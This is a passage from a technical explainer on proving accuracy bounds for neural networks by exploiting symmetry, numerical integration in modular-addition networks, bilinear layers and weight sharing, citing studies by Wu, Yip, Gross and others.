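penalty(z) = Σₖ ReLU[h(u(k)) − h(k)], where u = x⁻¹zy⁻¹

The inputs and the answer now appear only in the combination u. Read from right to left, u undoes y, applies z, and then undoes x. If z is the correct answer xy, these steps cancel and u leaves every number in place. Each term is then h(k) − h(k) = 0, so there is no penalty. Any other answer makes u move some numbers. If the five heights are all different, at least one number then moves to a greater height, so the penalty is positive. The correct answer therefore always has the highest score.

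A version with three numbers has nine neurons, which is small enough to write out. In this example, the heights are h(1) = 0, h(2) = 1 and h(3) = 3.

| What u does | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Leaves everything in place | 0 |
| Swaps 1 and 2 | 1 |
| Swaps 2 and 3 | 2 |
| Swaps 1 and 3 | 3 |
| Sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Sends 1 to 3, 3 to 2 and 2 to 1 | 3 |

For each of the 36 pairs of inputs, the six possible answers get these six penalties in some order, and the correct answer always gets 0. So running the circuit on one pair is enough to show that the correct answer wins by 1 on all 36.

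A trained S5 network adds up the outputs of several circuits. Some use larger sets of points, with a neuron for each pair of points, and a very small one tracks whether a permutation is even or odd. If every circuit is exact, each output depends only on u, so their sum does too. Wu and colleagues' verifier therefore runs the idealised network on a single input pair and finds the margin between the correct answer and the runner-up. That margin is the same for all 14,400 input pairs, so the ideal saving for the idealised network is a factor of 14,400.

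The number of neurons a circuit needs may also explain which circuits training produces. Two kinds of circuit both use four dimensions, but one needs five points and 25 neurons, while the other needs ten points and 100 neurons. Earlier researchers had noticed that networks learn the first far more often, but didn't know why. Wu and colleagues found that, across all the kinds, the fewer points a circuit needs, the more often networks learn it. In this task at least, training seems to produce circuits with fewer neurons more often, and these are also the shortest to describe.

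### The cost of bounding the gap

A trained network only approximates these circuits. The verifier takes the network's weights and an interpretation, which assigns each neuron to a circuit and a role within it. It builds the idealised network from the interpretation, checks that the conditions for the symmetry hold, and finds the margin. For each pair of inputs, it then bounds how far the real network's scores can be from the idealised ones. A pair counts as correct only if this bound is smaller than the margin.

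The deviations don't share the symmetry, so the gap differs from pair to pair, and the verifier has to go through all 14,400. It still saves work by not calculating 120 scores for each. Let r be the list of 128 activations in the real network and r̃ the same list in the idealised one. The two networks' scores for any answer differ by at most

A‖r‖ + B‖r − r̃‖ + C

where ‖r‖ is the length of r as a vector. A is the greatest error in the output weights for any answer, B the greatest length of the idealised output weights for any answer, and C the greatest error in the bias. The verifier computes A, B and C once. For each pair, it then needs only the activations and the exact error in one score, that of the correct answer. The price is some looseness, since the formula assumes that all the errors line up in the worst possible way.

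The main costs, ignoring constant factors, are as follows.

| Task | Calculation | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Run the real network on every pair | 14,400 pairs × 128 neurons × 120 answers | 221 million |
| Run the idealised network on one pair | 128 neurons × 120 answers | 15,000 |
| Bound the gap on every pair | 14,400 pairs × 128 neurons | 1.8 million |

Bounding the gap takes about 120 times as many steps as running the idealised network once, but 120 times fewer than brute force, because the number of steps is no longer multiplied by the number of answers. For a group of n elements and a layer of m neurons, the number of steps grows as mn³ for brute force and mn² for the verifier, a saving of a factor of n.

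In practice the saving was smaller still. In Wu and colleagues' tests, brute force took an average of 2.20 seconds per network and the verifier took 0.75 seconds, a factor of about three. The step counts leave out a good deal of the verifier's work, such as calculating two sets of activations for every pair and checking the interpretation. At this group size, such overheads probably offset most of the factor of 120, but they should matter less for larger groups.

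Wu and colleagues also derive a looser bound that considers the deviations for each x and each y separately, rather than for every pair. The computation it requires grows only as mn, about as fast as the computation needed to read the weights. But their verifier uses the tighter bound, which requires more computation.

Gross, who worked on both studies, told Filan that the job has two halves. The first is to explain how a set of idealised weights gives the right answer, which is where the symmetry is used. The second is to explain how this particular network comes to do roughly the same thing. Gross agreed that the second half is fiddly and offers little insight, but pointed out that the same matrix arithmetic had worked for finding the largest number, for modular addition and for groups, so it might need to be invented only once.

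### The networks that the explanation fits

The verifier certified an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks. The mean bound was 50.4%, but most bounds were either close to 100% or exactly 0%.

Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found two ways that networks departed from the symmetry. In some, the direction that defines the heights varied between neurons in the same circuit. Relabelling the sum then no longer removes x and y, because the heights depend on the neuron. These networks also had higher loss (a measure of error that takes confidence into account) and larger weights, which suggests that training had ended at a worse solution.

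In other networks, a circuit lacked neurons for some of the pairs (i, j). The relabelling matches each neuron's contribution for one input with another neuron's contribution for a different input, so it fails if the second neuron doesn't exist. Wu and colleagues speculate that such a network approximates the full sum with fewer terms, much as networks trained on modular addition approximate an integral.

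Leaving out both kinds of network raises the mean bound to 91.7% for the remaining 55. That figure makes the explanation look better than it is, because the excluded networks fail conditions that the verifier itself requires. The two means imply that the 45 excluded networks contributed practically nothing to the overall mean. The explanation works well for about half of the networks and gives no guarantee for the rest, although they multiply permutations just as accurately.

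In the networks that the idealised version does fit, replacing the real weights with the idealised ones lowered the loss in every case. The deviations therefore weren't helping the network, which is further evidence that the idealised version captures what matters. But the deviations are still large enough to prevent other guarantees. Wu and colleagues tried two ways of bounding the loss instead of the accuracy, and neither gave a meaningful result.

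The approach was less successful on other groups. Inspection showed the explanation failed for 48% of networks trained on S4, the 24 permutations of four numbers, and for 78% of those trained on A5, the 60 even permutations of five. Missing pairs were the more common problem there. Groups that need many points relative to their size seem especially prone to missing pairs, since a complete circuit needs a neuron for every pair of points.

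### The coset explanation

Dashiell Stander and colleagues had already proposed a different explanation for networks trained on this task. They noticed that each neuron's input weights are nearly constant on large sets of permutations called cosets. The circuit above explains why, because the input neuron (i, j) receives from y depends only on where y sends j. The 120 permutations therefore fall into five sets of 24, and every permutation in a set gives the neuron the same input.

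Wu and colleagues wrote a verifier to exploit this structure by checking one case per class, but its bound was 0% for every network. The coset explanation correctly limits the weights to a few values, but it doesn't specify those values or how a neuron's weights for x relate to its weights for y, so the verifier has to assume the worst case for both. It could prove a positive margin for the idealised network, but the bound on the gap was always larger than that margin. The sets also differ between neurons. Two permutations that are equivalent for neuron (1, 1) may be quite different for neuron (1, 2), and only a symmetry that all the neurons share puts whole inputs into the same class.

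A bound of zero doesn't refute the coset explanation, and Wu and colleagues allow that a less pessimistic verifier might prove a better bound. Stander and colleagues had also supported the explanation with experiments that altered parts of the network and measured the effect. Wu and colleagues repeated these experiments on networks trained to add on a clock with 53 hours. The group for this task has no cosets of the required kind, because 53 is prime, so the coset explanation can't be true of these networks. The experiments still gave similar results. For example, reversing the sign of one input's weights reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing the signs for both inputs left it above 99%. The original results were therefore only weak evidence for the coset explanation, although different results could have counted against it.

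### Rotated detectors in a vision model

Multiplication in a group is an unusually symmetric task. Researchers have also found symmetry in networks trained on photographs, though it is much less exact. The best-known examples come from InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes neurons in one of the network's early layers that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each responding most strongly to a different orientation. When the researchers rotated an image that activated one of these curve detectors, its response faded and the detector for the next orientation responded instead. *Curve Detectors* counts ten of them in that layer, which together cover all orientations.

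In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the same group catalogued many more families, whose members differ in orientation, size or hue. Deeper in the network, rotated copies become rarer and mirror images, such as detectors for left-facing and right-facing dogs' heads, become more common. The weights between detectors have a similar symmetry. If T rotates every detector to the next orientation, the weights from T(a) to T(b) are approximately the weights from detector a to detector b, rotated by the same angle.

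Symmetry makes the weights shorter to describe. Consider four curve detectors 90 degrees apart in one layer and four more in the next. There are 16 connections between them, each a small grid of weights. With exact symmetry, the grid depends only on the angle between the two detectors, so four grids and a rule for rotating them are enough. Similarly, two layers of ten detectors need ten grids instead of 100. A family of k orientations therefore shortens the description by at most a factor of k, before any corrections for inexact symmetry.

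Olah and colleagues didn't measure the saving for the whole network, but they give two rough figures. For shifts in position, InceptionV1 needs one neuron per feature where a brain would need tens of thousands of copies at different places, though this symmetry comes from the architecture, which applies the same weights all over the image. They also hope that building in other symmetries might make early vision simpler by "another order of magnitude". The obstacles they list are that someone has to find the families, some families have missing members, and a neuron's connections may differ slightly from those of others in its family.

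There is good evidence that the families are real. Olah and colleagues trained a new network in which half of the neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies, and it developed counterparts of many of InceptionV1's families, including the curve detectors. The network's accuracy was very poor because they did not try to tune it. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of a small network by hand according to their account of the curve detectors. Its responses approximated those of the original detectors across a range of orientations and radii. Some of the family members that seemed to be missing may also exist. Gorton (2024) used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks used to find features spread over several neurons, and found additional curve detectors that were not visible when looking at neurons one at a time.

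In *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023) later measured how common such symmetry is. They rotated images by multiples of 90 degrees and, for each feature, looked for another feature in the same layer whose response to the rotated image matched a rotated copy of the first feature's response to the original. They scored each match by the correlation between the two responses. In the early and middle layers, networks were much more likely to have separate features for different orientations than single features that ignore orientation, which fits the families in InceptionV1. The effect was weaker in later layers, and weaker in a vision transformer than in convolutional networks, the type InceptionV1 belongs to.

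They also trained the same architecture at four widths and found that wider versions were less equivariant to shifts in position. They suggest that equivariant features arise from a need to compress, which is weaker in a network with spare capacity. The experiment was small, used small images, and tested shifts rather than rotations. If the pattern holds more generally, symmetry will shorten explanations of large networks by a smaller proportion, even though those explanations most need shortening.

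A network designed to be symmetric may be only approximately so. *Using and Abusing Equivariance* (Edixhoven, Lengyel and van Gemert, 2023) studied networks designed to respond to rotations and reflections in a perfectly regular way, and showed that changing the input width by a single pixel could make the symmetry only approximate. The cause is subsampling, where a layer keeps only some positions, such as every second one. In a row of five pixels, the layer keeps the first, third and fifth, whichever end you count from. In a row of six, it keeps the first, third and fifth from one end, which are the second, fourth and sixth from the other. The networks learned to use this irregularity during training.

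These families are also difficult to turn into proofs because a collection of photographs rarely contains the same picture at two angles. In the S5 task, the inputs include every pair of permutations, so the symmetry always maps one input to another that also needs checking. With photographs, even if a network treated rotated pictures exactly alike, a verifier would still need a separate check for nearly every one. Rotational symmetry in a vision model therefore shortens the description of its weights, but not necessarily a proof about its accuracy.

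### Synonyms and capital letters

Filan raised an obvious objection to extending these results to language models: language doesn't seem to be symmetric. Networks that multiply group elements were always likely to be symmetric, because group theory is practically the study of symmetry.

Gross replied with a broader notion of symmetry. Studying modular addition had suggested to him that a symmetry consists of differences between inputs that are irrelevant in the same way across many cases. Language has such differences too. A network should treat synonyms much alike, and it usually treats two capitalisations of a word alike. Gross argued that any network that generalises must do something similar, because it can handle a new input only by ignoring some of the ways it differs from familiar ones.

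Pairs of interchangeable tokens would greatly reduce the number of texts to check, but a proof about all possible texts would need much more than that. Suppose that a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and that every token is interchangeable with exactly one other. Checking one text of 1,000 tokens then covers a class of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ texts, or about 10³⁰¹. But there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible texts of that length, which leaves about 10⁴³⁹⁸ classes to check.

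A proof about a fixed collection of real texts is more realistic, and Gross had this case in mind. A verifier could find texts that differ only in how they capitalise a word and check just one of them. Gross expected that merging such cases would leave the bound intact, but that most existing interpretability results that go beyond "the network treats these cases the same" would "completely destroy the bound". He hadn't tested these predictions on a large model.

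Exact symmetries are hard to find even here. "Polish" and "polish" are different words, and so are "US" and "us". "Big" and "large" are synonyms, but a big sister isn't a large sister, and swapping the two words changes the answer to a question about how many letters the word has. A verifier would have to restrict each rule to the contexts where it holds, then bound how differently the model treats the two versions in those contexts. In the S5 networks, computing that bound used up most of the saving, even though the task was exactly symmetric. The safest rules also apply least often, since few texts in a real collection are identical except for a capital letter.

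## Nonlinear layers: replacing a sum over neurons with an integral

The permutation networks contain ReLU, but they would keep their symmetry with almost any other function in its place, because relabelling only changes the order of the terms in a sum. Most nonlinear layers can't be simplified this way. Gross told Filan that nonlinearities seem to be the hardest parts of a network to compress.

### Why ReLU stops layers from merging

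A stack of k linear layers, each an m × m matrix, can be multiplied out to a single matrix with m² entries. Putting ReLU between the layers prevents this, so the description needs all km² entries.

A network with ReLU generally can't be described by a single matrix, as a two-layer example shows. The first layer turns a number x into the pair x and −x, and the second adds the pair. Without ReLU the output would always be 0, but with ReLU between the layers it is |x|. No matrix can compute |x|, since a matrix that sends 1 to 1 must send −1 to −1. The network acts like one matrix for positive x and another for negative x. A larger layer also acts like a matrix once you know which neurons are on. But 512 neurons have 2⁵¹² combinations of on and off, and even if most of them never occur, too many remain for an explanation to cover one at a time.

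*Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) shows a way around this for one small network. The network adds two numbers from 0 to 58 and gives the remainder after division by 59. It is a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, and its attention always gives the two numbers equal weight. After training on 80% of the 3,481 possible pairs, it gave the correct answer for every pair.

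Earlier researchers had established the MLP's inputs and outputs by running it on every pair. With 128 activations feeding each neuron, that takes roughly 3,481 × 512 × 128 = 228 million steps. Yip and colleagues wanted a method whose running time grows only with the number of weights plus the number of inputs, which is about 69,000 steps here.

### Adding angles

The network places the 59 numbers around a circle. At frequency 12, each number is 12/59 of a turn past the previous one, so 59 steps lead back to the start. This network uses frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22. In the formulas below, k is the frequency times 2π/59, so the number a sits at angle ka.

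Attention averages the positions of a and b on a circle, which gives the midpoint between them. This midpoint lies at angle k(a+b)/2, and its distance from the centre is cos(k(a−b)/2), where a negative value means the opposite direction. To find the sum, the network needs twice that angle, k(a+b). Doubling an angle isn't a linear operation, so the MLP has to do it.

Most of the neurons respond almost entirely to one frequency, and each has its own phase φ, which is the angle by which its response is shifted around the circle. Up to a scale factor, its activation is

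ReLU[cos(k(a−b)/2) · cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)]

The neuron multiplies this by cos(kc + 2φ) and adds the result to the score of each possible answer c. The phase in the output weights is therefore twice the phase in the input weights. Yip and colleagues found this by plotting the output phase against the input phase. For frequency 12, a straight line fits with an R² above 0.99.

The factor cos(k(a−b)/2) is the same for every neuron of a given frequency, so its size can move outside the sum. What remains is a sum over neurons of

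w · ReLU[cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ)

where w is the neuron's weight. This has the form of a numerical integration. Each neuron contributes a rectangle of width w, and the rectangle's height is the value of a curve at φ. If the phases cover the circle and the widths match the gaps between them, the total approximates the area under the curve:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(k(a+b−c))

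with φ running from −π to π. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer.

One frequency would not be enough in practice. At frequency 12, an answer that is 5 too high gets 99.4% of the correct answer's score, because 5 × 12 = 60 is only one more than 59. At frequency 18, the same wrong answer gets −98.7% of the correct answer's score, which is almost the lowest possible, so adding the scores across frequencies separates the two answers.

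An earlier version of the work, *ReLU MLPs Can Compute Numerical Integration* (Yip, Agrawal and Gross, 2024), presented this as evidence against the idea that neurons are merely switches that detect features. The neurons here jointly produce a continuous quantity, and none of them detects a particular sum.

### The shift that removes the inputs

The identity looks as though it should depend on a, b and c in a complicated way. A change of variable shows that it doesn't. Let θ = φ + k(a+b)/2. Then 2φ = 2θ − k(a+b), and the integral becomes

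∫ ReLU(cos θ) cos(2θ − δ) dθ, where δ = k(a+b−c)

The limits have moved by k(a+b)/2, but the curve repeats after a full circle, so they can move back without changing the area. The second cosine expands to cos 2θ cos δ + sin 2θ sin δ. ReLU(cos θ) takes the same value at θ and −θ, while sin 2θ changes sign, so the sine term integrates to zero. This leaves

cos δ · ∫ ReLU(cos θ) cos 2θ dθ

ReLU is zero on half of the circle, and the integral of cos θ cos 2θ over the other half is 2/3 for all inputs. The inputs now appear only in cos δ, which is the score the network needs.

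This is the same step as relabelling the sum in the permutation networks. Changing a or b rotates the roles of the neurons around the circle, and a full circle of neurons looks the same after any rotation. The output phase is doubled because the rotation is k(a+b)/2, but the score has to depend on k(a+b). When cos(k(a−b)/2) is negative, the roles rotate by an extra half circle, which doubling turns into a full circle, so the score keeps the same form.

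With a finite number of neurons, the symmetry is only approximate, because a rotation usually moves a neuron's role close to another neuron but not exactly onto it. The network's error is therefore that of approximating an area by rectangles, a standard problem in calculus.

### One error bound for all inputs

To bound this error, Yip and colleagues first split ReLU(x) into x/2 and |x|/2. The x/2 half is linear, so matrix multiplication can handle it. For the |x|/2 half, they use the fact that the curve's slope is never steeper than 2, whatever a, b and c are, so at a distance d from a neuron's phase, the top of its rectangle is at most 2d from the curve. Adding these worst cases over all the rectangles gives a bound that depends only on the neurons' phases and widths. A second sum covers the neurons whose output phase isn't exactly double their input phase.

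A verifier can compute both sums in one pass over the neurons, and the result holds for all 205,379 combinations of a, b and c. Comparing this result with the typical size of the integral takes another 59 evaluations. The number of steps is therefore proportional to 512 + 59, whereas for brute force it would be proportional to a product of such numbers.

The table gives the errors as a fraction of the integral's average size. A value of 1 would be no better than assuming the layer's output is zero.

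| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed relative error | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| True relative error, by brute force | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The guarantees are well below 1, so the explanation compresses the layer. But they don't bound the network's accuracy, because Yip and colleagues leave out several smaller terms, such as the layer's constants and the activations that bypass it. They list a complete bound as future work.

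At least one of the smaller terms matters to how the network works. The factor cos(k(a−b)/2) is close to zero for some pairs. For two numbers that are 27 apart, it reduces the signal from frequency 12 to under 3% of its maximum. A formula with this factor accounts for 86% of the variation in the network's scores, but the same formula without it accounts for 98%, so something in the network must be compensating. Yip and colleagues trace this to a weaker wave in each neuron at twice its main frequency. That wave adds most to the correct answer's score when the main one nearly vanishes.

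### How common the pattern is

Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks from different random starting points. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights, and another 27 had fewer than ten neurons that didn't match. Within the 100, they tested each frequency of each network separately, 358 cases in all. In 82% of these, all the true errors they measured were below 0.1. For those cases the median bound was 0.40, compared with 0.85 for the naive bound that takes the integral to be zero. (These figures are absolute errors, so the median bound is 47% of the naive one.)

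This success rate is higher than the permutation explanation's, but the test is also easier because it doesn't require a guarantee about accuracy. About a third of the networks didn't meet the first condition exactly, and the bounds don't cover them.

### Why the rectangles fit so well

For the four frequencies in the table, the true error is 11 to 16 times smaller than the guaranteed bound. The proof adds up the errors as if they all had the same sign, but many of them cancel. Where the curve rises, a rectangle centred on its neuron is too high on one side and too low on the other. Similarly, a stretch of the circle with too many neurons may lie next to one with too few.

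Irregular spacing causes much of the bound's looseness. At frequency 12, the average gap between phases is about 3 degrees, which implies about 116 neurons, but the gaps vary by nearly 3 degrees. If those neurons were evenly spaced and equally weighted, the same formula would give a bound of roughly 0.10. The real network's bound is 0.70, although its true error is only 0.05. Yip and colleagues don't know how to compute the cancellation efficiently, and their attempts to account for uneven density gave bounds that were too crude. So the integral explains what the neurons add up to, but not why such an irregular set approximates it so accurately.

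Later work by He, Wang and colleagues (2026), *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, gives part of an answer. They studied simpler networks that add modulo 23 and found the same doubled phases, spread nearly evenly. When they replaced ReLU in a trained network with |x| or x², without retraining, accuracy stayed at 100%, but x or x³ reduced it to about 4%, the level expected from guessing. The useful part of ReLU here is evidently the part that gives the same value for x and −x, as the split into x/2 and |x|/2 suggests.

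The cancellation is easy to check for x². Squaring the cosine produces the desired term and two unwanted ones, which depend on 2φ and 4φ. Both vanish if the sines and cosines of 2φ and 4φ each sum to zero over the neurons, which takes one pass over the neurons to check. He et al. proved that if all frequencies are also equally represented, the correct answer has the highest peak, and the false peaks at 2a and 2b are half as high. For |x| there are infinitely many unwanted terms, but they shrink quickly. Checking the first few dozen might give a tighter bound than one based on slope, with computation still proportional to the number of neurons.

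### Carrying the method to other layers

Yip and colleagues suggest that some of the four main steps of their derivation could work for other MLP layers, even without an exact formula for the integral:

1. Split the input into directions that affect the desired output and directions that don't. Here these are a + b and a − b.
2. Write each neuron's input as a product of a function of the first and a function of the second.
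3. Relabel the neurons according to the relevant direction, so that their activations depend only on the irrelevant one. This is the shift from φ to θ.
4. Compress the two parts separately.

Replacing the sum with an integral also requires the neurons to lie along a curve, at least locally. Each neuron's weight must be roughly proportional to the gap between its neighbours, and neighbouring neurons must respond similarly to every input. A layer that handles thousands of unrelated features is unlikely to meet these conditions as a whole, but a group of neurons within it might. For example, InceptionV1's curve detectors vary along a single variable, though approximating the integral with ten of them would mean using very wide rectangles. Yip and colleagues warn that the work is highly labour-intensive and would need to be automated to be practical.

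Most of the direct follow-up studies modular addition or closely related tasks. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports the same aligned and spread-out phases in a generalised version of the task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that MLPs and transformers learn one abstract algorithm for modular addition, and extends the account to networks with several hidden layers. But training doesn't guarantee the pattern. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) describes a single neuron that does not settle on a single frequency.

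*Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) approximates ordinary nonlinear layers without looking for a curve. It derives formulas for the quadratic function closest to a given layer, assuming the layer's inputs follow a Gaussian distribution. For a network that classifies handwritten digits, a quadratic function accounted for over 95% of the variance in the outputs, although Belrose and Rigg had to refine it with samples because the exact calculation was too large. A quadratic is much easier to analyse than a layer of ReLUs, but the unexplained variance measures average error, and a proof would need to bound the worst-case error.

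*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) approximates the average over inputs, rather than the sum over neurons that Yip and colleagues replace with an integral. Its algorithm tracks the mean, spread and finer statistics of the activations from layer to layer, without running any input through the network. For ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it outperformed random sampling with the same amount of computation, in some cases by a factor of over 100. However, these networks were untrained, with random weights, and the algorithm gives an estimate rather than a guaranteed bound.

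### Bilinear layers

One can also build the network from layers that are easier to analyse. Many current language models use gated layers, in which each neuron computes two weighted sums of its inputs, applies a nonlinear function to one of them and multiplies the two. A bilinear layer leaves out the nonlinear function. A neuron in such a layer might compute (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂), which equals x₁² − x₂². The layer is still nonlinear because it multiplies inputs together, but every neuron's product can be expanded in this way. A table with one coefficient for each output and each pair of inputs therefore describes the layer exactly for every input.

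That table may have far more entries than the layer has weights. With 512 inputs and 512 outputs, it has 512³ (about 134 million) entries, or about half that after merging x₁x₂ with x₂x₁. The table shortens the explanation only if it has a simple structure, as it does in small image models. In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) wrote each output as a sum of squared patterns, ordered by importance. In a digit classifier, keeping a handful of the 512 patterns for each digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. They also trained a bilinear network on a puzzle whose labels depended on similarity to a hidden target image. One pattern dominated the weights, and they could identify the rule from it without looking at any data.

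Stacking bilinear layers multiplies more inputs together, up to 2ᴸ at a time for L layers, so writing out the full table soon becomes impossible. In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) avoid this by simplifying one layer at a time while accounting for the others. They removed about 70% of the dimensions of a three-layer network that reads house numbers in photographs, without reducing its accuracy. They can guarantee that the simplified network's coefficients stay within a chosen distance of the original's, but they leave a bound on the simplified network's loss to future work. The bilinear network reached 85.4% accuracy, compared with 87.3% for the same design with ReLU.

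Bilinear networks also let us check exactly whether two networks compute the same function. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) gives a similarity score, calculated from the weights alone, that equals 1 only if the two functions are identical up to a positive scale factor. The score detected a backdoor that made a network classify any picture stamped with a small black diamond as a 9, which comparing outputs on normal pictures had missed. The paper also applies the score to a two-layer language model with bilinear attention. A score slightly below 1 is harder to interpret, because it averages over random inputs and could hide a large difference on a few of them. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues doubt that a comparable test is practical for ordinary networks.

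Using bilinear layers seems to reduce performance only modestly. *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* reports that language models with 500 million parameters needed about 4% more training data when built with them and, after several caveats, gives a personal estimate of between 15% worse and 10% better. The larger obstacle is that deployed models don't use bilinear layers. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) notes that gated layers remain the default and concludes that a bilinear model has to be trained from scratch. That may be too pessimistic, since *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) found that fine-tuning could make TinyLlama, an existing model with 1.1 billion parameters, bilinear. Any explanation or proof would then apply to the converted model, not the original.

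## Weight sharing: one set of weights used many times

Copies that training produces, such as the rotated curve detectors, match only approximately. Weight sharing makes the copies identical by design, so an explanation doesn't need to correct for differences between them.

### Counting the weights

A convolution applies one small grid of weights, called a filter, at every place in an image. Suppose the image has 28 × 28 pixels and the filter is 3 × 3. The filter fits in 26 × 26 = 676 places. At each place, it multiplies the nine pixels by its nine weights and adds the results. With separate weights for each place, the layer would need 6,084 weights instead of nine.

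Each layer of a transformer uses the same weights at every token position. If the residual stream has 512 dimensions and the MLP layer has 2,048 neurons, the MLP layer's two matrices hold 2 × 512 × 2,048 weights, or about 2.1 million. If each position in a 1,000-token text had its own weights, the layer would need about 2.1 billion.

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time. At every step, it applies the same function to the new item and a hidden state, a list of numbers carried over from the previous step. A looped transformer feeds the output of a stack of layers back into the same stack several times before predicting a token. For example, Ouro-2.6B, one of the models studied in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026), runs its 48 layers four times, which gives it the depth of a 192-layer network.

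| Form of sharing | Weights in one set | Uses | Weights without sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 filter | 9 | 676 places | 6,084 |
| MLP layer in a transformer | 2,097,152 | 1,000 positions | 2,097,152,000 |
| Looped stack of 48 layers | 150,994,944 | 4 loops | 603,979,776 |

(The last row isn't Ouro's real size. It assumes layers like the one in the row above, plus 1,048,576 weights each for attention.)

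In all three cases, the description consists of one set of weights and a count of its uses. A count of 1,000 takes ten bits. This is shorter than describing a hypothetical network with separate weights for each use. But the file that stores a looped model already lists each layer only once, so sharing can't make an explanation shorter than that file. Sharing does keep the explanation from growing with the size of the image, the length of the text or the number of loops.

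Sharing weights doesn't reduce faithfulness, but it does reduce capability somewhat. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) estimated in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* that running a block of layers r times is worth about r^0.46 separate blocks, so four loops are worth about 1.9. A model with 410 million weights and four loops did as well as an ordinary model with 580 million, but training it took as much computation as training an ordinary model with a billion.

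Ekbote, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026), in *How to Loop Your Transformer*, found that extra loops help less and less and eventually do harm. They then relaxed the sharing slightly. In the simplest version, loop l uses the matrix W + BₗAₗ, where all loops share W and BₗAₗ is a small adjustment that takes few numbers to specify. This is the two-part code again, with a shared block and a correction for each copy. In a model with 300 million weights, the adjustments increased the number of weights outside the embeddings by 1.1% to 4.3%, while doubling the number of layers increased it by 51.4%. The adjustments made little difference with two loops but clearly helped with four or eight. The model with twice as many layers was still better for about the same training computation.

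### Charging for a repeated string once

Chatterjee and Sudijono (2026), in *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*, define a description length that accounts for repetition. They write a network as a string of digits, commas and a few markers, in which a bracketed part followed by a count is repeated that many times. A list of 1,000 ones takes 2,000 symbols written in full, but only 15 when written as (1,)*1111101000, with the count in binary. A network's description length is the length of the shortest such string that expands to its weights.

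For any short program in a simple language with addition, comparisons, if statements and for-loops, there is provably a network with a short description that computes the same function. An ordinary statement becomes one or two layers. A for-loop becomes a group of layers repeated B + 1 times, where B is a limit on the value of every variable. Most inputs need fewer passes than that, so each group also computes a switch, which is 1 while the loop counter is in range and 0 afterwards. When the switch is 0, the group restores the values from before the pass. This lets all the copies be identical, however many passes an input needs.

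For a program with L statements and V variables, the description length is at most

c · L³V² · log₂ B

where c is a constant. The network has at most 8L different layers, and each is at most 4LV neurons wide, so a layer has on the order of L²V² weights with about log₂ B binary digits each. Repeating a group of layers adds only the digits of the count.

One of their programs tests whether a number up to N is prime, with L = 11, V = 9 and B = N². For N = 1,000, log₂ B is about 20. But the program has three nested loops, so the full network contains about 10¹⁸ copies of the innermost layers, far too many to run. The description is short only because it leaves out the work of carrying out the repetitions. (Even a very simple rule, repeated many times, can behave in ways that are hard to predict.)

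The theorem also implies that the shortest network that fits n random examples of a program's output has a chance of error on a new example at most proportional to L³V² · log B ÷ n. However, Chatterjee and Sudijono construct their networks by hand and don't show that ordinary training finds the shortest network or anything close to it.

### The same weights receive different inputs

Sharing reduces the number of weights to describe but not the number of cases to check. If each pixel in the convolution example is either black or white, each of the 676 places can receive any of 2⁹ = 512 patterns, for a total of 346,112 cases.

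To check only the 512 patterns, a verifier needs to know that neither the filter's response nor the correct response depends on where a pattern appears. Weight sharing guarantees this for the filter's response, since the same pattern produces the same response everywhere. The correct response depends on the task. It is the same everywhere if the filter should detect vertical edges anywhere in the image, but not if it should detect them only in the top half. Even when both conditions hold, the 512 checks cover only this layer. Later layers combine responses from many places, and there are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible images.

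Position matters more in a transformer, because the vector that reaches a shared MLP layer usually contains information about its position, and attention has already mixed in earlier tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the first MLP layer can receive 50,000 different vectors at position 1, but up to 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, at position 10. Even the small transformers that find the largest of four numbers use the same weights at all four positions but treat the last number differently, because the network's output comes from that position.

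### One argument for every step

In a recurrent network, each step starts from the result of the previous one, so the number of possible hidden states can grow with every step. The obvious way to verify such a network is to unroll it into a separate copy for each step and check the whole chain. This brings back the repetition that weight sharing removed, and it is slow because the worst-case time for exact verification grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

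*Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) instead uses an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every step preserves. Its simplest example is a network with one neuron that remembers its last value, starting from 0. At each step, the neuron adds the new input to that value and applies ReLU. The inputs lie between −3 and 3, and the aim is to prove that the output stays below 16 for five steps.

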